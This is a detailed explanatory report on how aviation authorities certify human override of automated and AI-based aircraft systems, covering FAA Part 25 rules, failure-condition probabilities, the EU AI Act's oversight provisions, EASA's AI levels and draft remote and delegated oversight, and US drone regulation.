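# Human override of autonomous aircraft: how to validate it for certification, and when human intervention fails

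## What a human override is and why certification depends on it

A human override is any action by which a person stops, replaces or redirects what an aircraft's automation is doing. Examples include a pilot pressing the autopilot disconnect button and a remote pilot ordering an uncrewed aircraft to abandon its landing and climb away. The operator is the person who holds the override, and may sit on board, fly the aircraft from the ground, or supervise several aircraft at once. Aviation rules usually use "operator" for the company that runs the flights, which this report calls the "operating company". Before a new design enters service, an aviation authority has to find it safe. If the argument for its safety includes a person stepping in, that argument needs evidence that the person can do so.

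Suppose an airliner is descending through 3,000 feet with the autopilot flying. A sensor fails and feeds the autopilot a false reading, and the autopilot starts to push the nose down. Within seconds the aircraft is losing 6,000 feet a minute, a rate that would bring it to the ground in half a minute. The pilots have less time than that, because pulling out of the dive also uses up height. For their override to save the aircraft, five things have to be true:

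- The control works. Pressing the button has to remove the autopilot's commands, even if the fault behind the dive has disturbed other systems too.
- The pilots notice. A warning, or the motion of the aircraft itself, has to reach them while they are busy with something else.
- They understand enough to pick the right action. In an automation surprise, where the automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain, a pilot may pull against the autopilot when disconnecting it would have ended the problem.
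- They have enough time to do all this.
- The aircraft can still recover. A disconnection at 300 feet comes too late if the pull-out needs 800.

If any one of the five fails, the aircraft is lost. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers on showing that aircraft systems are safe, addresses several of them together. When a crew must act immediately, the warning should alert them while both the aircraft and the crew are still capable of preventing a catastrophe.

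### Type certification and failure conditions

Type certification is the authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to show that it does, and each analysis, test or inspection used to show this is a means of compliance. The FAA accepts design reviews, analyses, ground tests, flight tests and simulator tests, alone or in combination. It describes its own methods as acceptable but not the only ones, and recommends that applicants agree on theirs with the agency early.

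The central rule for an override is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which covers the equipment and systems of transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. It works through failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft and the people in or around it, given the phase of flight and the weather or other circumstances. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing, and put the effect in a class. The class then fixes how often the condition may occur. These are the FAA's figures:

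| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: on the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote: on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote: on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
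| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

For minor conditions the number is only a reference, and the applicant does not have to calculate anything. The average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years will fly 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would expect a particular catastrophic condition to occur 0.09 times in those hours.

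No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, even if its calculated probability is low enough. The FAA also treats the figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, so a design that meets them may still need more evidence.

Engineers consider the override when they choose the class. If nobody acts, the dive in the example kills everyone on board, so the condition is catastrophic. If the pilots stop it in time, the result may be frightened passengers, a few injuries and a brief rise in the crew's workload, which is a major condition. This change in class raises the permitted frequency from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of ten thousand. The same judgment determines whether the design meets the single-failure rule. If one bad sensor is enough to start the dive, the design breaks that rule unless the crew's action keeps the outcome from being catastrophic.

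The FAA lets applicants count crew action in this way, though not as a substitute for sound system design, and it expects them to work out what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing. It does not expect them to quantify the probability of crew error, which its guidance describes as not currently feasible. If the crew can recognise the failure indications and the required actions do not overload them, the applicant may assume they will carry out those actions satisfactorily.

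A little arithmetic shows how much rests on that permission. Say the autopilot fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour and pilots fail to recover from it one time in a hundred. The fleet then loses aircraft to this fault at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophe. To get down to 10⁻⁹, pilots could fail only once in ten thousand attempts, and no practicable simulator programme could establish a rate like that. So the human enters the calculation as a yes or a no. A wrong yes leaves the paperwork in order and the aircraft far more dangerous than the paperwork implies. (The 2024 guidance also carries out an instruction from Congress, given after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times.)

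The equipment that supports the override can also fail. If a warning system fails without any indication, the human can't be relied on to notice the problem it was meant to report. The FAA therefore has applicants treat the loss of a warning as a failure condition and classify it as major unless they can show otherwise. If a failure and the loss of its warning would together be catastrophic, the combination has to be extremely improbable.

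### Human-in-command

Human-in-command is the principle that a person decides when and how to use an automated system and can overrule it. The phrase came from outside aviation and entered European policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and civil society and advises the EU's institutions. The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion adopted on the committee's own initiative on 31 May, dealt with AI in the economy and society at large. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, wanted people to keep control over machines at all times. In the EESC's press release, she said that besides having technical control, people should decide whether to use AI in everyday life, for which tasks and on what terms.

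Two years later, on 8 April 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group that the European Commission had set up, published its ethics guidelines, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page names human-in-command as an approach to oversight, alongside two older terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and steps in when necessary. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and can choose not to use it in a given situation or override its decisions.

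A pilot who must confirm each change of altitude before the autopilot makes it is in the loop. A pilot who watches the autopilot fly the approach, ready to disconnect it, is on the loop. A pilot exercises command in the broader sense when she decides before departure that the crosswind is too strong for an automatic landing and that she will land by hand. Even a disconnect button that always worked would not give her the power to make that decision if company policy or the aircraft's design forced her to use the automatic landing.

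Drone regulation has produced a finer scale that shows the two halves of the idea coming apart. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, reproduces it in its paper on autonomy. As AIA sets it out, an advisory committee to the FAA on flights beyond the pilot's sight proposed four levels:

- in the loop, where the pilot controls the aircraft by hand;
- on the loop, where the pilot directs the aircraft without commanding its movements and can intervene when necessary;
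- over the loop, where a human supervises but no pilot intervenes tactically during the flight;
- out of the loop, where no human can engage with the aircraft in flight at all.

An over-the-loop supervisor may have full power to decide whether the aircraft takes off but very little power to change what it does after that. A manufacturer could fairly describe such an aircraft as under human oversight, but it would still fail the first condition in the dive example.

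AIA points out that the newest airliners already have automatic flight control functions that the pilot on board cannot disable. A pilot can therefore command an aircraft without being able to disable every function in it, so an applicant has to specify which functions the override covers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how they share work with people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It wants that person to have a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery thought through.

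### The pilot in command

Aviation law had a concept of command long before AI policy did. Under the US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025), a paper from the pilots' body the European Cockpit Association, cites comparable provisions in international and EU rules and counts overriding faulty automation among a pilot's basic duties.

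Section 91.3 is an operating rule that gives the pilot legal authority over the aircraft and responsibility for it, but it does not provide a means of overriding the automation. If the automation does not release control, the pilot cannot exercise that authority. Evidence for an override therefore has to come from the design and from trials, not from quoting section 91.3 in a compliance document.

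*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM International, distinguishes control authority from command authority. An autopilot has control authority over a narrow task, and the pilot can often take it back. Command authority includes the power to depart from the rules in an emergency, which US regulations give only to the pilot in command, not to the operating company. Blanks and colleagues think automation may one day do everything the pilot at the controls now does without acquiring that power. They leave open whether a pilot has to exercise command in real time or could do so by setting up the automation's behaviour before the flight.

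If advance configuration did count, an aircraft could be lawfully under command while nobody was able to stop it. AIA, an industry group, wants the FAA to recognise that the "person" in the definition of pilot in command can be the whole organisation responsible for the flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants final authority to stay with an independent individual. Both groups have interests at stake, and the law may go either way. AIA's reading would make an override harder to validate, because a simulator can test whether a person notices a dive and how quickly they react, but it can't test an organisation that way. Even where the company holds the legal authority, the safety case has to identify the person who will act.

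Even now, it is not always obvious who is in command of an aircraft. US regulations often do not specify this when more than one pilot is in the cockpit, according to Speciale and Venhuizen's law review article *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*.

### Autonomous aircraft

The word "autonomous" causes more trouble than any of these terms. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, has defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". Shively (2017) quotes this definition from ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) in *Autonomy and Automation*, a draft paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft. The same wording appeared in a 2011 ICAO circular, which ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, quotes in its glossary entry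 *autonomous aircraft*. ICAO added in the circular that it was not considering fully autonomous operations.

Read with that definition, the sentence "every autonomous aircraft shall have a human override" contradicts itself. An aircraft that complied would stop being autonomous. Other bodies define the word in ways that leave room for an override, as AIA's collection of definitions shows:

| Source of the definition | What "autonomous" means | Can a human still intervene? |
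|---|---|---|
| ICAO | The aircraft does not allow pilot intervention in managing the flight | No |
| JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities | By design, and in normal conditions, the pilot cannot intervene immediately in a phase of the flight | Not immediately |
| EASA, on drones | The drone can fly safely without a pilot's intervention and cope with unforeseen emergencies | The definition leaves it open |
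| ASTM | The system can choose a new course of action without a predefined plan, and has the authority to | The definition leaves it open |
| US Department of Defense | The system turns human goals into tasks and performs them without human interaction | Yes, in an emergency, perhaps after a long delay |

ICAO's 2015 manual defined an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without pilot intervention. Under that definition, a remotely piloted flight became autonomous whenever the radio link dropped out, which put it outside the manual's scope even though several chapters discuss lost links. ICAO's own specialists wanted to undo this effect. Shively proposed classifying systems by predictability. A system that follows preset rules and always gives the same output for the same input is automated, whether or not the pilot can reach it. A system whose behaviour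 no one can reliably predict is autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene, and an example of human-autonomy teaming if the pilot can.

This solves the lost-link problem, but it does not help much with overrides. Shively's examples of plain automation include a predictable system that the designers have deliberately closed to the pilot, such as engine fuel metering. So we can't tell whether a person can override an aircraft from whether it is called "automated" or "autonomous." ICAO's current online list of *Frequently Used Terms* has no entry for autonomous aircraft. It defines a remote pilot-in-command, and its entry for unmanned aircraft covers both those that people control from elsewhere and those that fly a programmed route without intervention.

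It is safer to keep both adjectives out of the requirement. Shively recommends describing automation by system, task and context, and a requirement can do the same by stating, for example, that the remote pilot shall be able to break off an automatic landing at any point above a stated height while the radio link is working. A second requirement must then cover what the aircraft does when the link is down.

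### Verification and validation

Once the requirement exists, the applicant must verify that the override works as specified and validate that the specified override prevents the harm when real operators use it. The FAA makes the same distinction for aircraft systems in general, saying that developers should validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

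In the dive example, the specification might require the autopilot to release the controls within half a second of a press on the disconnect button. Engineers can test that thousands of times on a rig, with many kinds of injected faults, and every test could pass. But a crew who meet the failure without warning in a simulator might spend twelve seconds working out why the nose is dropping, and press the button too low for the aircraft to recover. The override would have met its specification, but the specification would be wrong because it limited the autopilot's response time and not the crew's, an omission that more rig testing would not reveal.

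The official vocabulary doesn't follow this distinction neatly. Where a safety analysis relies on crew action, the FAA lists three checks and calls all of them verification. The applicant has to confirm that the system provides the indication, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time. The first check is about equipment and the other two are about people, so a hardware test team given all three will probably do only the first well.

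The guidance also gives applicants a fairly free choice of how to answer these questions. The FAA tells them to consult engineers, pilots and human factors specialists and to consider service experience, and says complex situations may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. Expert judgment may well be enough for a familiar failure with a practised response. It is weaker evidence for a new kind of automation, because the specialists have no service experience to draw on and know in advance which failure they are discussing. If the review or the trial shows that the crew cannot do what the analysis assumes, the FAA tells applicants to change the task or the system.

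## Establishing which override rules apply

Before an applicant can specify an override, it has to know which rules the authority will apply. As of December 2026, regulations in force, proposals and discussion papers all use much the same language about human oversight, so they are easy to confuse. A regulation in force is binding, though not always on the manufacturer. A proposal, such as EASA's draft specifications for AI or the FAA's draft rule for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight, may still change. A discussion paper is not binding by itself, but an authority can impose a passage from one on a single project.

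Which rules apply depends on the aircraft, where the human sits, and whether the automation counts as AI. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest paper, the agency's AI work covers systems that infer their outputs from training data or encoded knowledge. A conventional autopilot instead follows instructions that engineers wrote line by line, so an airliner with one needs to meet only the long-standing airworthiness rules. If the manufacturer replaces the autopilot with a neural network, those rules still apply, and so does the AI material.

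### Large aeroplanes with pilots on board

The US airworthiness rules for airliners, Part 25, have one section largely about taking over from the automation, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*. It covers the autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, and has these main requirements:

- Each pilot has a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, and one for the autothrust on the thrust levers. Both are within reach while the pilot's hands are on those controls.
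- A pilot who pushes or pulls against the engaged autopilot must not create a potential hazard by doing so. The same goes for moving the thrust levers against the autothrust.
- When the autopilot disengages, each pilot gets a warning that they can see and hear, and that they cannot mistake for any other in the cockpit.
- In normal conditions, disengagement may disturb the flight path only slightly. In rare or abnormal conditions a larger disturbance is acceptable, as long as recovery does not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
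- The system shows its current mode, the state that determines how it responds to a given input, along with any mode that is armed and waiting. The position of a selector switch does not count as showing it.

The section therefore covers both a pilot who presses the button and a startled pilot who pulls hard on the control wheel without pressing anything, so a test programme has to include each case.

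The manufacturer also has to assess, under section 25.1309, what happens if the pilot presses the button and the autopilot stays engaged. Take the dive from the previous section, with an autopilot fault that occurs at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and suppose that a dive with a dead disconnect button kills everyone on board. The combination has to stay at or below 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the button may be dead on no more than one in ten thousand of the occasions when the fault strikes. Now suppose the button's circuit fails silently at 10⁻⁶ per hour. If crews test it every 100 hours, the chance that it is dead at a random moment is about 10⁻⁶ × 50, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is good enough. If they test it every 1,000 hours, the chance rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times too high. So a maintenance interval can decide whether an override is acceptable. (This assumes the two failures are independent. If one fault could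 both start the dive and kill the button, the design would break the single-failure rule and the multiplication would be meaningless.)

Under the section, even a malfunctioning flight guidance system must not put hazardous loads on the aeroplane or take it hazardously far off its path, assuming the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". The section doesn't put a number on "reasonable", which is a large gap. An applicant could satisfy every clause about buttons and warnings and still base the safety case on a guess about how many seconds the pilot will take to respond.

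Some systems that move the control surfaces fall outside section 25.1329. Section 25.672 applies to stability augmentation or any other automatic system that an aeroplane needs to meet the handling requirements. Pilots must be able to make the initial response to a failure of such a system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching off the system or its failed part, or by overriding the failure with a normal movement of the controls. If a function has no off switch, the applicant has to show that moving the controls is enough. On some airliners, such functions include envelope protection, the control laws that stop the aircraft from exceeding set limits of speed, attitude or load. Section 25.672 also requires a warning for any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it, which the pilot must be able to notice without watching for it.

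Section 25.1302 is broader and covers all the equipment that the crew uses from their seats. A trained crew must be able to safely perform the tasks that involve this equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. A disconnect function three menus deep on a touchscreen might fail the intervention requirement even if it works every time, because a crew in a dive cannot search for it. Equipment that uses a neural network may have difficulty meeting the predictability requirement, even if its disconnect button works perfectly.

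Section 25.1322 governs alerts. Warnings and cautions are both for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness, but a warning also calls for an immediate response, while a caution calls for a later one. Both have to get the crew's attention through at least two senses. The difference in urgency helps explain why the regulations in the eCFR require a warning for the loss of the autopilot, which may leave nobody flying, and only a caution for the loss of the autothrust.

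EASA's counterpart to Part 25 is CS-25, a set of certification specifications with the same section numbers and largely similar wording. Its legal form differs in that EASA issues the specifications by its own decision, and they bind an applicant once the agency includes them in the certification basis, the list of requirements for a particular aircraft type. An applicant who wants both approvals should compare the two texts clause by clause, since the FAA and EASA amend them at different times.

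### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has a more explicit override requirement than any of these. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

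That last phrase suits a factory robot, which can freeze where it stands, but an aeroplane at 35,000 feet flies on when its AI stops. Whether the result is safe depends on what takes over. With an alert pilot at the controls, the safe state is manual flight after a small disturbance, which is roughly what section 25.1329 already requires. With a remote pilot on a poor radio link, it may be a preset route home. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low. Pressing the stop button may increase the danger if the drone responds by landing straight down over a crowd. An applicant who wants to use Article 14's wording therefore has to define the safe state for each phase of flight, including how long it lasts and what happens next.

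Aircraft manufacturers do not have to comply with Article 14 directly. The Act sorts EU product laws into two lists, and the aviation regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, is on the list of laws that keep their own approval systems. For high-risk AI in products on that list, Article 2(2) switches off most of the Act. What remains is mainly the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a provision on testing in real-world conditions, and a block of articles that amend other laws. (The list mentions the aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely, so AI in a crewed airliner is even further from the Act's direct reach.)

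Article 108, one of the Act's amending articles, links Article 14 to aviation. Its text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, adds a paragraph to several articles of the aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Until it has adopted such a rule, Article 14 gives an authority nothing to enforce against an aircraft design.

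Anyone working from a briefing written in 2025 will have an out-of-date picture of this. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out to simplify the Act and to amend the aviation regulation again. Parliament voted for an agreed text on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. For aviation it did four things:

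- It brought forward Article 108, which has applied since 27 July 2026.
- It added the same "take into account" duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. The preamble calls this a technical correction.
- It rewrote the definition of a safety component.
- It postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Because Article 2(2) already keeps those obligations away from aircraft, this date does not start an Article 14 duty for an aircraft manufacturer.

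Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the preamble, a function meant solely for automation or convenience is not a safety function. An AI landing system is still a safety component, even though its purpose is to automate a task, because its failure during a landing endangers everyone on board, which is enough to meet the second criterion.

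The AI Act's link to aviation rules is looser than its link to machinery rules. The European Union moved machinery onto the same list as aviation in 2026, but told the Commission to write new machinery requirements that "ensure" that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", and to have them apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, and there is no deadline. It must also respect the technical particularities of the sector and leave existing certification arrangements alone. Aviation rule-makers can therefore adapt "halt in a safe state" to flight, but they can also weaken it.

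### EASA's AI levels and its 2025 proposal

EASA is writing the aviation rules on human override and basing them on a scale of AI levels. The scale below combines the broad levels in EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific authorities with the finer division of Level 3 that mefby describes.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
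| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, understand or choose | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Selects and carries out actions | Oversees it fully and can override it at any moment |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Watches over it from a distance and can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Takes no part |

An override is therefore part of what makes a system Level 2. If the crew cannot override the AI, the applicant has built either a Level 3 system or a deficient Level 2 one. EASA's examples include a system that taxies an airliner, which the agency studied with Boeing. The crew can override and disconnect it at any time, according to the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aeroplane can brake to a stop and give the crew time to think, whereas the same override at 50 feet above the runway may come too late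 to help.

EASA seems aware of this. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant who claims Level 2 because there is an override button, without evidence that a crew could use it in time, should expect that question.

EASA's formal proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Article 14. The drone blog 120magl lists among the draft's contents a specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, which is a sensible starting point for an applicant who has to justify an override. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal was open for comment for three months and covers Levels 1 and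 2. It therefore offers no draft specification for an aircraft on which the AI has full authority.

The draft also describes trustworthy AI only for aviation as a whole and leaves the connection to each branch of aviation law for later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, divides the work into four parts. The general framework and its means of compliance come first, followed by the adaptations to each domain, starting with those that Article 108 covers. The regulations that EASA intends to amend include those on initial airworthiness, air operations, pilot licensing and unmanned aircraft.

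Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would begin those domain adaptations in 2026, but EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference did not list it among the agency's recent deliverables. Without that proposal, an applicant for an airliner or a drone has a general draft on human oversight but no final text connecting it to the airworthiness rules for that aircraft.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the direction of the draft and wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. This goes further than demanding an override. At Level 2 the AI makes some decisions and acts on them while a person watches, so sole human authority would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3. If EASA accepted the objection, applicants would have to design for a pilot who approves actions before they happen, and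 they would need quite different evidence about attention and timing.

### When a discussion paper becomes a requirement

EASA's concept papers came before the proposal and are more detailed. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It offers usable objectives, though EASA states that they are not definitive or detailed guidance. EASA also warns that it may refer to them in individual projects, for example through a certification review item, which records how EASA and an applicant will settle a particular issue.

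EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a binding requirement that the authority sets for one design because the existing rules did not foresee some feature of it. Two manufacturers with similar AI could thus face different override requirements, depending on when each applied and what EASA wrote into each design's certification basis. An applicant should ask the agency early which objectives it intends to impose, and get the answer in writing, because the published paper does not determine which ones will apply.

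### Remote oversight and delegated oversight

Level 3 appears in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human may be "either remotely present, or not present". The public has until 12 August to comment. This is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, and EASA's work on Level 3 has not gone beyond this draft.

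mefby describes the two forms of oversight that the draft introduces. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

Remote oversight differs from remote piloting. A remote pilot directs the flight and has some ongoing picture of it, whereas a remote overseer may be doing something else until the alert sounds and then has to build that picture from nothing. The overseer therefore depends on the alert far more than a pilot in a cockpit does. If the AI makes a dangerous error and raises no alert, the override offers no practical protection. An applicant relying on remote oversight would also have trouble defending the FAA's default classification of a lost warning as major, because no pilot is there to notice the problem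 by other means.

Delegated oversight raises a legal difficulty because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, and an independent computer is not one. EASA can argue that the aviation regulation only obliges rule-makers to take Article 14 into account, which leaves room for a substitute that achieves the same protection. That reading is defensible, but no court has tested it. Until EASA turns delegated oversight into a rule or a special condition, an applicant can't cite it as a means of compliance. A later section covers whether such a system can do a human's job.

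### AI and drones in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act for aircraft. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually within the existing safety system, and distinguishes AI that is trained and then frozen from AI that keeps learning in service. This distinction matters for an override because what crews learn about a system's behaviour in a trial is only reliable if the system stays the same afterwards. The roadmap is a plan of work and creates no override requirement. An AI autopilot on a US airliner must meet the Part 25 sections above and any special conditions the FAA adds.

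Part 107 is the binding rule for small commercial drones of up to 55 pounds. It allows flights within the pilot's sight and permits limited flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under waivers and exemptions, as AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains. It requires a remote pilot in command who can direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. Without a waiver, one person may not pilot several drones at once. A single small drone flown within sight must therefore have a pilot who can intervene, but the law sets no standard for how quickly or how well.

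Part 108 would change this for larger drones and longer flights. Under the proposal, published in August 2025, operating companies could routinely fly drones of up to 1,320 pounds below 400 feet and out of sight without seeking a waiver each time, according to AIN. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA had sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but that its substance was not yet public. The rule was still at that office on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had already missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year, so 7 December is not a reliable date for planning a certification programme.

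One of the two parts of the final text that will matter most for an override is how far it lets a person steer the drone by hand. If it restricts manual control, the override will consist of commands such as "hold", "return" or "land now". The applicant will then have to validate that those commands, and people's timing in choosing them, keep the flight safe.

The other is who has to give way. In some circumstances the proposal would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones, which Ryan describes as a change to existing right-of-way rules. The FAA reopened public comment on that point in January 2026. A distant supervisor would find it hard to see such an aircraft, so an override would be weak protection against a collision. The more the final rule makes the crewed aircraft's pilot responsible for keeping clear, the less the drone's applicant may have to prove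 about its own supervisor, but the danger of a collision will be the same.

### Override requirements by operation

The table below shows the override rules as of early December 2026. International flights are also subject to ICAO's standards for remote pilots, which a later section covers.

| Operation | Override demanded | How firm the demand is |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board, conventional automation | A quick disconnect for each pilot, no hazard when a pilot overpowers the autopilot, and a response to failures that needs no exceptional skill or strength | Binding in the US under Part 25, and in the EU once EASA puts CS-25 into the certification basis |
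| Pilot on board, Level 2 AI | The same, plus the ability to override the AI at any time | The airworthiness rules bind. The AI addition rests on EASA's concept papers and binds only through a special condition |
| Remote pilot, one small drone in sight (US) | A person able to direct the aircraft, with no set standard of speed or success | Binding under Part 107 |
| Remote pilot or supervisor, larger drone out of sight (US) | Unknown until the FAA publishes Part 108 | Proposal; final text under review |
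| Supervisor of several aircraft | In the US, one person may not pilot several small drones at once without a waiver. Under EASA's remote oversight, a person steps in when alerted | The US limit binds. Remote oversight appears only in a draft discussion paper |
| No human | Under EASA's delegated oversight, an independent system takes the place of a human override | Draft discussion paper only. Part 107 still requires a remote pilot in command |

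## Specifying what the override must do

The requirement that "the human can override the automation" is too vague to test. The airworthiness rules supply only part of the missing detail, and the applicant has to specify the rest: what the operator does, what flies the aircraft afterwards, and what condition the aircraft is in when the operator takes over.

### Five kinds of override

| Action | What flies the aircraft afterwards | What the operator must then be able to do |
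|---|---|---|
| Disengage: switch the automation off | The operator, by hand | Fly the aircraft from whatever speed, height and attitude the automation left |
| Overpower: move the controls against the automation | The operator alone, if the push disconnects the automation; otherwise both at once | Tell which of the two is happening, and disconnect if the automation is still engaged |
| Select a lower level: for example, replace route-following with a fixed heading and height | A simpler automatic mode | Set its targets and take over the tasks it does not cover, such as avoiding terrain |
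| Redirect: order a new route or landing site | The same automation, with a new goal | Pick a place the aircraft can reach, and check that the automation has accepted it |
| Terminate: end the flight at once, for example by cutting the motors and opening a parachute | Nothing, or a fixed sequence that nobody can alter | Judge, before acting, where the aircraft will come down and who is there |

Redirecting the aircraft helps little when the automation is faulty, because the same automation flies the new route. A drone drifting off course because of a navigation fault may also miss the alternative landing site. Terminating the flight doesn't depend on the automation working, but the operator cannot reverse it, and it is seldom acceptable for an aircraft with people on board. An applicant therefore needs a separate requirement for each override action that the safety case relies on.

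### Eight properties

Each requirement then has to cover eight properties. Some of the detail below comes from the FAA's February 2001 policy statement ANM-99-01, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*.

- **Reach.** The requirement states where the operator's hands are and what else is going on, such as turbulence or smoke.
- **Force.** An upper limit keeps the action within any qualified pilot's strength. A lower limit stops a knock from triggering it.
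- **Number of steps.** Every press, menu and confirmation counts as a step.
- **Feedback.** The operator has to learn whether the override took effect. Under the FAA's policy, the sound that marks an autopilot disconnection continues until the pilot cancels it, which takes a second press if the pilot disconnected with the button.
- **Protection against accidental use.** A guard over a switch provides this, but adds a step.
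- **Independence.** The override should not rely on the sensor, computer or power supply whose failure it is meant to deal with. The FAA wants a second, readily accessible way to disengage the autopilot unless failure of the button is extremely improbable.
- **No automatic re-engagement.** The automation stays off until the operator deliberately restores it. (On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could activate again after pilots had countered it.)
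- **A controllable aircraft at handover.** The requirement sets limits on speed, attitude and trim at the moment the operator takes over. Trim is the setting that lets an aircraft hold its attitude without a steady push or pull on the controls.

### How measurable are the pilots' own criteria?

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) attempted such a specification in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*, a position paper that it published on 12 November 2025. The paper covers any system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust.

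| IFALPA's criterion | Can a tester check it as written? | What the applicant has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots can completely disengage a malfunctioning system | Yes, system by system | A list of systems, and the faults present during the test |
| Pilots can select a lower level of automation | Yes | Which level, and which tasks it still performs |
| Pilots can immediately undo an automatic reconfiguration | Partly: the control either exists or it doesn't | A time for "immediately", and the cases in which undoing would be dangerous |
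| Disengagement is "simple and intuitive" | No | A maximum number of steps, and a success rate among pilots who have not just rehearsed it |
| System status is clear "without any ambiguity" | No | A question to put to pilots during a trial, such as which mode is active, with a time limit and a pass mark |
| Taking control needs no exceptional skill, alertness or strength | Strength only, using the force limits in section 25.143 of the US rules | Trials for skill and alertness |

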